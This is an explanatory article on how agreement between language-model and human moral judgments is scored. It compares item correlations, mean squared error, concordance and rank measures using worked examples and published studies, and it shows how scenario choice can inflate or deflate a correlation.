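# Metrics for scoring agreement between language models and human moral judgments

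## What is being compared: human answers, model answers and four ways to score them

Studies of moral agreement compare people's answers with those of a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers write short descriptions of conduct (someone yells at a waiter, someone steals a parking space), ask both people and the model how wrong it is, and calculate how close the two sets of answers are. Psychologists care about the result because a model that answers as people do might help them test a questionnaire before they pay anyone to fill it in. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, often read the result as a sign of whether a model has learned those values.

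Early work treated agreement as a prediction task, an approach that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the ETHICS benchmark of 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues used this collection of moral questions to test whether GPT-3 and other models could predict ordinary people's responses. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.95 with average human ratings, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step. Later studies, some of them using newer models, have reported much weaker agreement. The results vary partly because the studies used different models and scenarios, and partly because they differed in what they counted as "the human answer".

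### How such a study runs

In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 72 scenarios from the 2023 work and wrote a changed version of each, varying how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was and whether the act was intentional. The new versions guard against the possibility that a model had seen the old scenarios in its training text. The researchers recruited 727 people online, matched to the United States population by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) through 0 (neutral) to +4 (extremely moral). They gave four models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the same scenarios and scale and asked for a single number each time.

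Many people have rated each scenario, but the model has rated it only once. The team can average the human ratings and compare that average with the model's rating. The team can also collect more information from the model by asking the same question hundreds of times (repeated sampling), asking how people's answers would be split, or describing a particular person and asking for that person's answer (persona prompting).

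Other teams have done nearly every step differently. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, recruited no participants and instead took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. They collected 51,776 of those verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, and asked each model for as many verdicts as the forum had supplied. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used 14 pairs of imaginary patients that earlier researchers had shown to human participants. They took each model through all 14 pairs in the original order, with its earlier answers still in the conversation, and repeated the sequence 60 times. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short items from ETHICS and had three people from a pool of five judge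 each one.

"Human judgment" may mean the answers of a demographically balanced sample of adults, Reddit users who chose to comment, or three annotators. Readers can't tell which from an agreement score alone.

### One table, four targets

Every such study starts from a table with a row for each item (a moral scenario or statement that both people and the model judge) and a column for each rater. The invented example below has two items and five raters, who answer on the scale from −4 to +4.

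| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cashier pockets a coin that a customer dropped | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A woman reports her brother to the police for shoplifting | +2 | +2 | +1 | −4 | −4 |

The most detailed target is the full table of *individual responses*. The model must predict, for example, how Rater 4 judges the woman who reports her brother. The score is an error rate, an average distance between predicted and actual answers, or a correlation across all pairs of them. Dillion and Liu's team tried this with an international survey on family values. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and a few other facts, asked it to predict that person's answers, and compared 547,419 predictions with the respondents' actual answers.

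Averaging along a row gives the *item mean*. Both rows above have a mean of −0.6. Researchers compare item means with the model's ratings using an item-level correlation, which measures whether the two rise and fall together across items, or the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between them. Averaging can greatly shrink a data set. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), one sample of 742 people judged cases in which someone blew the whistle internally, externally, publicly or not at all. The study's main correlations use only four averages, one for each condition, and the uncertainty interval for one motive's correlation covers most of the possible range.

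A third option is the *majority label*, the side of the scale that more raters chose. The cashier's act gets the label "wrong", since three raters scored it below zero and none above. The sister's act gets the label "acceptable", by three to two, but its item mean is on the immoral side of the scale because the two raters who object gave more extreme ratings than the three who approve. A model that agrees with one of these summaries of her act must therefore disagree with the other. The score against majority labels is usually the share of items on which the model gives the same label, sometimes corrected for matches expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa.

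The last target is the *response distribution*, the share of people who chose each possible response. For the cashier, 60% chose −1 and 40% chose 0. For the sister, 40% chose −4, 20% chose +1 and 40% chose +2. The two distributions differ clearly, even though both have a mean of −0.6. Researchers measure how far a model's distribution is from the human one with total variation distance, earth mover's distance or Jensen-Shannon distance. Russo and colleagues had only two possible verdicts per dilemma, so they could simply subtract the model's share of "acceptable" from the human share.

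The individual responses are enough to calculate the other three targets, and the distribution is enough to calculate the mean and the majority. The distribution can't be recovered from a mean or a majority label, so it matters which of these a data set has kept. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition on predicting disagreement that released each annotator's answer, a single "hard" label and the full set of shares. The tasks were about language (sarcasm, irony, paraphrase) rather than morals, but moral judgments can be recorded in the same way. In one example, four people rated how sarcastic the reply "hi" was on a scale from 1 to 6. They answered 1, 3, 1 and 2, which the file records as a share of one half for 1 and one quarter each for 2 and 3. The competition scored systems separately on predicting the shares and on predicting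 each annotator's answer.

### What the response format allows

Some metrics are out of reach before anyone has answered a question, because the answer format has excluded them.

If binary verdicts are coded as 1 for acceptable and 0 for not acceptable, an item's mean is the share of answers that were "acceptable", so the mean and the distribution carry the same information. Binary verdicts don't record severity, however. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most people would call both murder and lying immoral, so a yes-or-no question doesn't show that one is judged worse than the other.

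A rating scale records severity and permits all four targets, though a majority label then requires a cut-off and a decision about how to count the two raters who gave the cashier a zero. Ratings are also ordered, so predicting +2 where people said +3 is a smaller mistake than predicting −4, and a distance between distributions should reflect that. Leonardelli and colleagues therefore used earth mover's distance for their rating scales and a simpler sum of differences for unordered categories.

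The kidney study uses a forced-choice format, in which respondents choose which of two patients should receive a single organ. The answer shows which patient a respondent prefers, not how good or bad either choice would be. Match rates and shares can still be calculated, but there are no severity ratings to average. Respondents also cannot record that they are undecided, which is why Dickerson and colleagues built further versions with a third option, such as flipping a coin. People used the third option much more than the models did, a difference the two-option version could not have shown.

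### What the field measures, and whether a majority can be right

Most researchers in this area compare a model's verdicts with a reference answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one collected verdicts from the models. Fifty-two (75%) compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, which might come from crowd workers or experts. Only 28 checked whether a model was consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and 27 assessed the quality of its reasoning. Ten assessed whether the verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral bounds whether or not it matched a particular reference. Sixty-six papers used a fixed set of cases, and 37 used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems.

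Snoswell and colleagues object to the reference standard itself. A better sample would answer the earlier criticism that crowd workers do not represent the people a system will affect, but this objection would apply even to a perfect sample. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most moral questions of any complexity, so a researcher has to aggregate their judgments before scoring a model against them. Different aggregation methods give different results, and the data cannot show which method is right. For example, the sister's decision to report her brother is acceptable by majority but immoral on average.

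They add, citing work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, that aggregated answers can contradict each other even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters are asked whether Ana promised to help a friend move, whether such a promise binds her when she is tired, and whether she did wrong by staying at home. All three agree that she did wrong if she promised and the promise bound her, and not otherwise. The first rater says yes to all three questions. The second thinks she promised but was not bound, and the third thinks she would have been bound but never promised, so both say she did no wrong. The majority therefore holds that Ana promised, that the promise bound her, and that she did nothing wrong by breaking it. A model that matched the majority on every question would give the same contradictory answers.

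Correlations, match rates and distances can still be useful, but they measure how close a model comes to what people said, not whether the people were right. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) went beyond comparing verdicts and assessed models on five dimensions of moral competence, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when information is missing. Some researchers who do score verdicts explicitly distinguish agreement from correctness. Machidon's team, for example, describe their majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". The makers of Delphi, an early system trained on a large bank of crowd judgments, drew criticism for failing to make this distinction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, they presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it had learned the opinions of a demographically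 narrow group.

A gap between a model and a human reference is therefore ambiguous, and the reference is occasionally at fault. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a benchmark on which models had scored poorly against philosophers' checklists of the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. They found that 44% of the checklists broke the benchmark's own rule about how general an entry should be, and that rewriting them to fit the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

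A match is ambiguous too, since two judges can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all from 2025, gave the majority label on 88% to 89% of Machidon and colleagues' items. On the everyday-morality items, annotators and models also ticked the principles behind a verdict of "wrong", such as harm or promise-keeping. The researchers measured overlap as the number of principles that both judges ticked divided by the number that either ticked. It averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, and only 0.42 between two people. The three models overlapped far more with one another, at 0.69, and this similarity may be the more distinctive finding.

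### Six scenarios and three models

A small invented data set shows how far the metrics can diverge. Ten people judge six scenarios as acceptable or not acceptable. Three models answer the same question about each scenario many times. The table gives the share of "acceptable" answers.

| Scenario | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
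| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

Scenarios 1, 2, 5 and 6 are easy items, on which all or nearly all raters agree. Scenarios 3 and 4 are contested, with the raters split six to four and four to six. Because the format is binary, each number in the "People" column gives both the item's mean and its full response distribution. It also determines the majority label, which is "acceptable" for the first three scenarios and "not acceptable" for the last three. The column does not show how each of the ten people answered.

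Model A gives the same verdict on a scenario every time. Model B's verdicts vary on all six scenarios, and how often it calls a scenario acceptable ranges from 10% to 90% of the time. Model C's verdicts vary on most scenarios, but it calls every scenario acceptable at least 60% of the time, including the one that all ten people reject.

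## Correlation across scenarios and the size of rating errors

In the six-scenario example, Model C leans towards approving even the act that everyone rejects, yet its answers correlate perfectly with the human ones. The best-known evidence that a language model can judge as people do, the 0.95 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, is also a correlation, so it does not measure how far the model's ratings were from the human ones.

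### What a correlation leaves out

Pearson's correlation coefficient (r) compares the human item means with the model's ratings of the same items. The researcher standardises each set of numbers by subtracting its average from every number and dividing the result by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the numbers spread around their average. Each item then has two standardised scores. The average product of these two scores across all items is r, which ranges from −1 to 1.

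The subtraction removes any constant difference between the two judges, and the division removes any difference in spread. A model can therefore rate every act half a point too leniently, or double every rating's distance from the middle, without changing r. In general, replacing each model rating y with a + b × y leaves r unchanged as long as b is positive. Model C's answers are an example, since each is 0.6 plus 0.4 times the human share. In scenario 4 the human share is 0.4, so Model C's share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Model C's average is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for humans, and its SD is 0.15, compared with 0.37 for humans, but neither difference affects r.

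Spearman's correlation discards more information than Pearson's r. It replaces each number with its rank and calculates Pearson's r on the ranks, so any change that keeps the items in the same order, even a nonlinear one, has no effect on it. Model C again gets 1.00. Model B gets 0.94 because it ranks scenario 4 above scenario 3, and Model A gets 0.88 because it has only two possible answers, so three scenarios tie at the top and three at the bottom.

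Rank correlation is a sensible choice when two measures have no common scale. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) used it to compare human evaluations of various actions with an index of how much models praised users who said they intended to do them. The correlation ranged from 0.65 for Meta's Llama 3 to 0.81 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Comparing order can also make sense when both judges use the same scale. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with those of trained observers. They used Kendall's tau instead of comparing the scores directly, because people and models both use rating scales in their own ways. Tau is the number of pairs of lessons that two judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The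 six-scenario example has 15 pairs. Model B orders 14 as people do and reverses one, so its tau is (14 − 1) / 15, or 0.87.

The argument applies only partly to moral ratings. Someone who rates a theft −3 and someone who rates it −2 may hold the same view of theft. But the midpoint of the moral scale separates "wrong" from "right", so a change from −1 to +1 reverses the judgment. Measures that compare only the order of ratings don't detect this change if every other rating shifts with it. Model C, for example, ranks all six scenarios correctly but gives them all positive ratings.

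### Three sources of error

Mean squared error (MSE) is sensitive to everything that r ignores. It splits into three parts:

MSE = (difference in means)² + (difference in SDs)² + 2 × SD of model × SD of people × (1 − r)

The average of any set of squared errors equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error is the difference in means, so its square is the first part of the split. The variance of the errors is the model's variance plus the human variance, minus 2 × r × the product of the two SDs. Because each variance is an SD squared, this rearranges into the other two parts.

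The first part measures how much too lenient or too harsh the model is overall. The second measures how much more or less spread out the model's ratings are than people's. The third is the error due to imperfect correlation, which depends on the two SDs as well as on r.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
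| Error from difference in means | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Error from difference in SDs | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| Error from imperfect correlation | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0 |
| MSE | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.140 |
| Lin's concordance | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.44 |

Model C is the best by correlation and Model A the worst, but Model B has the lowest MSE and Model C the highest, about ten times B's. The square root of the MSE is in the same units as the original answers. By that measure, Model C is typically off by 37 percentage points and Model B by 12.

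*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* standardised both lists before plotting them, with a diagonal line marking perfect alignment. Standardising sets the first two parts of the split to zero and both SDs to 1, which leaves an MSE of 2 × (1 − r). This MSE adds no information to r, and a model's ratings could lie on the diagonal even if the model praised nearly everything.

The last row of the table is a compromise that the statistician Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989. His concordance coefficient is

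2 × r × SD of model × SD of people / (variance of model + variance of people + (difference in means)²)

The denominator is the MSE that the two lists would have if their correlation were zero, so concordance is 1 minus the ratio of the actual MSE to this value. For Model C this is 1 − 0.140 / 0.252, or 0.44. Concordance equals r when the two lists have the same mean and the same SD, and otherwise it lies closer to zero. Like r, it has no units, so it is easier to compare across rating scales than MSE is. A low concordance can come from leniency, timidity or a poor ordering, so the means and SDs are worth reporting next to it to help identify the cause.

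### The 0.95 of 2023 and the case against it

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues drew their 464 scenarios from five published papers. They first gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 16 other scenarios as preparation, and checked that it had not memorised the test items. In one of the five data sets, the model's ratings also correlated above 0.93 with those of men, of women and of different age groups.

They called the finding "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgment might be unusually easy to predict because it depends heavily on features that a model can pick out of a text: whether someone acts on purpose, causes damage, and harms a vulnerable victim. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder et al., 2025), the result nevertheless came to be seen as evidence of a strong potential for replacing human participants, at least in structured tasks built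 on scenarios.

The 2023 paper also mentions some clear misses. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-3.5 was also harsher than people on killing enemies in war. Errors like these barely change a correlation over hundreds of items. If both sets of ratings have an SD of 2 points and the model misjudges one of the 464 acts by four points, half the length of the scale, the error adds 16 / 464, about 0.03, to the MSE and lowers r by about 0.004.

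Matthew Grizzard and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 *Scientific Reports* paper whose title begins "ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments". According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they collected ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations from 940 people. They compared the average ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the same version that had scored 0.95. The correlations were high again, but ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

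So the two teams did not disagree about the correlation. Rating good acts higher and bad acts lower stretches the ratings, which by construction does not change r. Whether the stretching matters depends on how the ratings are used. A psychologist who wants to know which of two insults people will find worse needs only the order of the ratings, but estimating how much worse people judge an intentional harm than an accidental one requires the distance between them, which stretching exaggerates.

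Grizzard's team also found that one model gave only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Ohio State University describes this as severe clumping, with the models giving identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Part of the contrast comes from averaging. The mean of many whole-number ratings can fall almost anywhere on the scale, while one person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine different scores. Clumping also lowers the correlation very little. If human means were spread evenly over the scale, and a model's ratings were those means rounded to the nearest of nine evenly spaced scores, r would still be 0.99. A high r is therefore no evidence that a model can distinguish similar acts. This is a practical problem for anyone using a model to choose two scenarios that differ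 slightly in severity, because with nine scores for 60 situations, six or seven situations share each score on average.

### Four models on 144 scenarios

The 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues reported both kinds of measure for its 144 scenarios, half of them original and half changed. The four models were GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), GPT-3.5-turbo (November 2023) and Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. The researchers asked each model for its own rating of an act and allowed two decimal places, so the answer format did not force the ratings to clump.

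The changed versions were partly a response to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, in which Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of the 2023 scenarios and found that the models' ratings then matched people's less well.

| Model | r, original scenarios | r, changed scenarios | MSE, original | MSE, changed | MSE, all 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 2.29 | 1.92 |
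| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Over all 144 scenarios, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, 0.97, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.93. Qwen had by far the smallest error. On the original scenarios, the four models look interchangeable by correlation alone, with values within 0.01 of one another, but their errors differ by a factor of three. GPT-5's correlation is 0.01 higher than Qwen's on the original scenarios and the same to two decimals on the changed ones, but its error is nearly twice as large on both.

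All four correlations fell on the changed scenarios, and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell the most. The average absolute error, which ignores whether a rating was too high or too low, rose by only 0.08 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20), so the data are consistent with no rise.

Dillion and colleagues found that the average difference between GPT-5's ratings and the human means on the original scenarios was practically zero, so the first part of the MSE is close to zero. Ratings between −4 and +4 cannot have an SD above 4, so with an r of 0.98 the third part is at most 2 × 4 × 4 × 0.02, or 0.64. The MSE is 0.90, so the rest must come from a difference in spread, even if rounding has hidden a slightly lower r. With more realistic SDs of around 2.5, the third part would be only about 0.25, and the difference in spread would account for most of the error.

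We can't tell from the MSE whether GPT-5's ratings were too extreme or too moderate. Too extreme is the better guess, given the earlier finding about text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, but that finding is about different models.

### How much a nonzero gap proves

Dillion and colleagues had two replies to Grizzard's criticism. One was that newer models show little directional bias, meaning they are neither too lenient nor too harsh on average. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original scenarios about 0.4 points too negatively, but GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen showed no detectable bias on either set of scenarios.

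This result is encouraging about the first part of the error, but that part was already small. GPT-3.5-turbo's squared bias accounts for about 0.14 of its MSE of 1.56. The test also can't detect the pattern that Grizzard's team described, in which a model rates good acts too high and bad acts too low, because the two kinds of error cancel in the average. A researcher would have to compare the SDs or test the good and bad acts separately to detect that pattern.

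The other reply concerns statistical significance. The absolute gaps between model ratings and human means were significantly greater than zero for all four models. But an absolute gap cannot be negative, so its average exceeds zero for any two lists of ratings that are not identical. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers split the human sample at random into two halves and compared their scenario means, repeating this 1,000 times. The halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was significantly above zero every time, so a significant gap is not enough to show that a model is misaligned with Americans.

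The models' errors are still not small, even with the significance test set aside. The root-mean-square errors are about 0.75 points for Qwen, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 1.4 for GPT-3.5-turbo. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times as large, or 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for GPT-5. These are roughly two and a half and three and a half times the 0.23-point gap between the two human halves. Each half also contains only half the raters, so the full-sample means used as the reference have less sampling noise than that gap suggests. Sampling noise therefore explains at most a small share of the models' error.

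An error of 0.6 points on a nine-point scale matters more for some uses of the ratings than for others. It would hardly affect a rough sorting of acts into grave wrongs, minor wrongs and good deeds, but it could hide the effect in an experiment where researchers expect two conditions to differ by half a point.

Dillion and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence could help identify its large errors by asking the three OpenAI models to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. GPT-5's confidence had almost no correlation with the size of its error (−0.02). Higher confidence went with somewhat smaller errors for GPT-3.5-turbo (−0.21) and somewhat larger ones for GPT-4o-mini (0.20).

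### A survey on which the ranking reverses

The same study used the 2022 module on family and changing gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which draws representative samples of adults in 32 countries. The main analysis covers 36 questions with fixed answer options, such as a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers asked GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to estimate the average human answer rather than give their own. The survey data came out in August 2025, after both models' training cutoffs.

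| Model | r, by country | MSE, by country | r, all countries pooled | MSE, all countries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

GPT-4.1 has the higher correlation, but Llama has the smaller error. The figures by country are calculated from 1,151 pairs of averages. The pooled figures are calculated from only 36 pairs, and the two models' pooled mean squared errors differ only slightly.

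These correlations are far lower than those for the moral scenarios, yet the MSEs are lower too. Much of the difference in MSE comes from the rating scales, so the raw values are not directly comparable. A five-point scale spans four points and the moral scale spans eight, so the same relative error produces a squared error four times as large on the moral scale. GPT-5's MSE of 1.00 on the moral scale corresponds to 0.25 on a five-point scale, and Qwen's 0.57 corresponds to 0.14.

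Other figures in the study show that the reversal between the two models has a different cause. Dillion and colleagues report that the line that best predicts the human averages from each model's estimates has a slope of 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.62 for Llama in the analysis by country. This slope equals r times the human SD divided by the model's SD. Dividing r by the slope therefore gives the ratio of the model's SD to the human SD, which is about 1.2 for GPT-4.1 and 0.8 for Llama. Putting these ratios into the formula for MSE gives an SD of about 0.64 points for the human averages. Very little of either model's error then comes from differences in mean or SD, and nearly all of it is in the third part, which is about 0.40 for GPT-4.1 and 0.33 for Llama.

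The third part multiplies (1 − r) by both SDs, so an imperfect correlation adds more error when the spread is wide. GPT-4.1 ordered the answers better than Llama did, but its estimates were spread too widely for their accuracy. Llama's estimates stayed nearer the middle, where a wrong estimate adds less error.

That fault is easy to correct if some human data are available. Shrinking each GPT-4.1 estimate towards the average by a factor of 0.49 would reduce its MSE from 0.43 to about 0.26, while the equivalent correction for Llama would reduce its MSE only from 0.34 to about 0.31. A researcher who can calibrate a model on human answers should therefore choose the one with the higher correlation, but if the estimates must be used uncorrected, the model with the lower error is the better choice. Concordance would not have settled the choice, because it compares the error with a benchmark that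 grows with the spread of the model's own estimates. It therefore favours GPT-4.1, as correlation does, with a value just under 0.6 compared with just under 0.5 for Llama.

Guessing 2.86, the overall human average, for every question in every country would give an MSE equal to the variance of the human averages, about 0.41. GPT-4.1 did no better than that, and Llama's MSE was about a sixth lower. In the pooled analysis, the constant guess would score about 0.23, level with Llama and slightly better than GPT-4.1. The correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 show that both models' ratings partly reflected which statements people agree with more, but without rescaling, most of that information did not translate into accurate estimates.

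Correlation and MSE also diverge in the results for individual countries. GPT-4.1's MSE was 0.31 for both Sweden and South Africa, but its correlation was 0.78 for Sweden and 0.57 for South Africa. Its correlation was higher for Denmark than for Spain (0.66 against 0.56), but so was its MSE (0.59 against 0.39). Ranking countries by their agreement with GPT-4.1 would therefore put Denmark ahead of Spain on correlation but behind it on MSE.

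## How the choice of scenarios raises or lowers a correlation

A correlation depends on the scenarios as well as on the model. A model with rough ratings gets a high correlation on a mixture of murders and rescues, but a much lower one on a list of petty thefts, even though its errors are no larger. Researchers can therefore raise or lower the correlation by their choice of scenarios, often without meaning to.

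Using only scenarios from the two ends of the rating scale inflates the correlation (r) between model and human judgments, because a model that can tell right from wrong will score well even if it makes no finer distinctions. When all the scenarios fall in a narrow band of the scale, r is lower because the model's errors are large compared with the differences between scenarios. Discussions of a surprising r often confuse these two effects.

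### Items at the two extremes

Suppose half the items describe clearly wrong acts and half describe clearly right ones. The human means average −m for the wrong acts and +m for the right acts, with an SD of s within each cluster. The model's ratings have the same averages and SDs. Let c be the correlation between the model's ratings and the human means within each cluster.

Over all the items, both sets of ratings average zero, so the variance of each is its average squared rating. That comes to m², from the distance of the clusters from the midpoint, plus s², from the spread inside them. The covariance, which here is the average product of the human and model ratings, is m² plus c × s². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

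r = (m² + c × s²) / (m² + s²)

With m = 3, s = 1 and c = 0, r is 9 / 10, or 0.90, even though this model's scores don't indicate which of two wrongs people consider worse, or which of two good deeds they consider better.

| | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3, s = 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| m = 3, s = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| m = 1, s = 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

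In the top row, even a model that reverses the order of the scenarios within every cluster scores 0.80. With tighter clusters, r can hardly fall below 0.95, however the model orders the scenarios within them. r is informative about the order within clusters only in the bottom row, where the clusters overlap.

Rank correlations are less affected because they don't depend on the width of the gap between the clusters. A model that correctly sorts acts into right and wrong but orders them at random within each cluster will average a Spearman correlation of about 0.75 and a Kendall's tau of about 0.5.

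The six-scenario example shows the same effect on a small scale. Model B has an r of 0.97 although it ranks the two contested scenarios backwards. The four easy scenarios contribute 0.64 to the sum of products that is divided by the SDs to give r, and the two contested ones contribute −0.01, for a total of 0.63. If Model B had ranked the contested pair in the right order, its r would have risen only to 1.00.

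With yes-or-no verdicts, the items people disagree on always have average scores near the middle, so they get the least weight in r. The link between disagreement and a middle score is weaker on a rating scale, where a mean near zero can also come from raters who all find an act neutral.

Researchers encountered this problem years ago in machine translation, where they judge an automatic quality score by correlating it with human ratings across a set of translation systems. One or two very bad systems can produce a high r even if the score agrees poorly with human ratings of the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) proposed a rule for identifying such outliers from their human ratings and compared the correlations with and without them. Removing outliers sometimes raised the correlation (for most scores, in the case of Gujarati–English), so the paper advises against reporting only the correlation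 without outliers.

The choice of items also affects rank correlations. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison of 75 search systems in which the rankings based on a language model's relevance judgments and on human ones had a tau of 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, which any judge could have identified, tau fell to 0.84, which is still high but means that the two rankings disagree on about 8% of pairs.

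### Items from a narrow band

A narrow range of scores can lower a correlation, a problem statisticians call range restriction. It has a long history in university admissions. A university that wants to know whether its entrance exam predicts success can measure success only among the applicants it admitted, whose exam scores are all fairly high. The correlation between exam scores and success is lower among them than it would have been among all applicants.

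The size of the effect follows from two assumptions. The model's ratings rise with the human means along a straight line, and they scatter around that line by the same amount everywhere. Dropping the extreme items changes neither the line nor the scatter. It only shrinks the share of the model's variance that comes from real differences between items. If u is the SD of the human means in the narrow set divided by their SD in the full set, then

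r in the narrow set = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

where r on the right-hand side is the correlation in the full set. With r = 0.95 and u = 0.3, this is 0.285 / 0.423, or about 0.67. A reader who saw only the two correlations might conclude that the model had become much worse at the task, but its ratings of the remaining items have not changed at all.

Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the better-known version of this formula, which runs in the other direction. Robert Thorndike's correction starts from the correlation in the restricted sample and estimates the one in the full sample:

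r in the full set = (r / u) / √(1 + r² × (1 / u² − 1))

The r on the right-hand side is the restricted correlation, and putting in 0.67 and 0.3 gives 0.95. The correction applies when researchers selected items on the predictor itself, which in a moral study means choosing them by their human means. If researchers chose the items by something else, such as severity ratings from an earlier study, they need a longer formula that also uses the correlations of those ratings with the new human means and with the model's ratings. Pfaffel and colleagues add that the corrected correlations are usually less biased than the raw ones, even when the assumptions fail somewhat.

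Range restriction may explain why the correlations in the 2026 study by Dillion and colleagues fell on the changed scenarios although the average absolute error hardly rose. This would happen if people's average ratings of the changed scenarios were closer together than those of the originals. A spread about two fifths smaller would be enough to lower GPT-5's correlation from 0.98 to 0.95 with no increase in scatter.

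### Thirty scenarios with an empty middle

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* lists the average human rating and the average GPT-4o-mini rating for each of its 30 original scenarios, so readers can check how much of the correlation comes from scenarios with extreme ratings. Participants rated how ethical each act was from −4 to +4. Schröder and colleagues gave the model the same instructions, a few rated examples and ten attempts at each scenario. The correlation between the average human and model ratings was 0.99.

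None of the 30 human means lies between about −1.9 and +2.4, so more than half of the scale is empty. Fourteen acts are clearly wrong, such as cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him, and sixteen are clearly good, such as helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection. The study does not report separate correlations for these two groups, but the figures below can be calculated from its printed averages. The intervals use the standard approximation for a correlation, which is rough for samples this small.

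| | Items | SD of human means | SD of GPT-4o-mini's ratings | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All acts | 30 | 2.89 | 3.77 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Wrong acts | 14 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.05 to 0.84 |
| Good acts | 16 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.09 | −0.56 to 0.42 |

The difference between the wrong acts and the good ones accounts for 98% of the variance in the mean human ratings. A set of scores with only two values, such as −1 for every wrong act and +1 for every good one, therefore correlates with those ratings at 0.992, slightly above GPT-4o-mini's 0.991.

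Agreement is lower when measured by counting pairs. The 30 acts form 435 pairs, and GPT-4o-mini orders all 224 pairs of one wrong and one good act as people do. It agrees with people on 56 of the 91 pairs of wrong acts, with 30 disagreements and five ties, and on 54 of the 120 pairs of good acts, with 62 disagreements and four ties. Kendall's tau over all 435 pairs is 0.56, compared with 0.51 for the two-value sheet.

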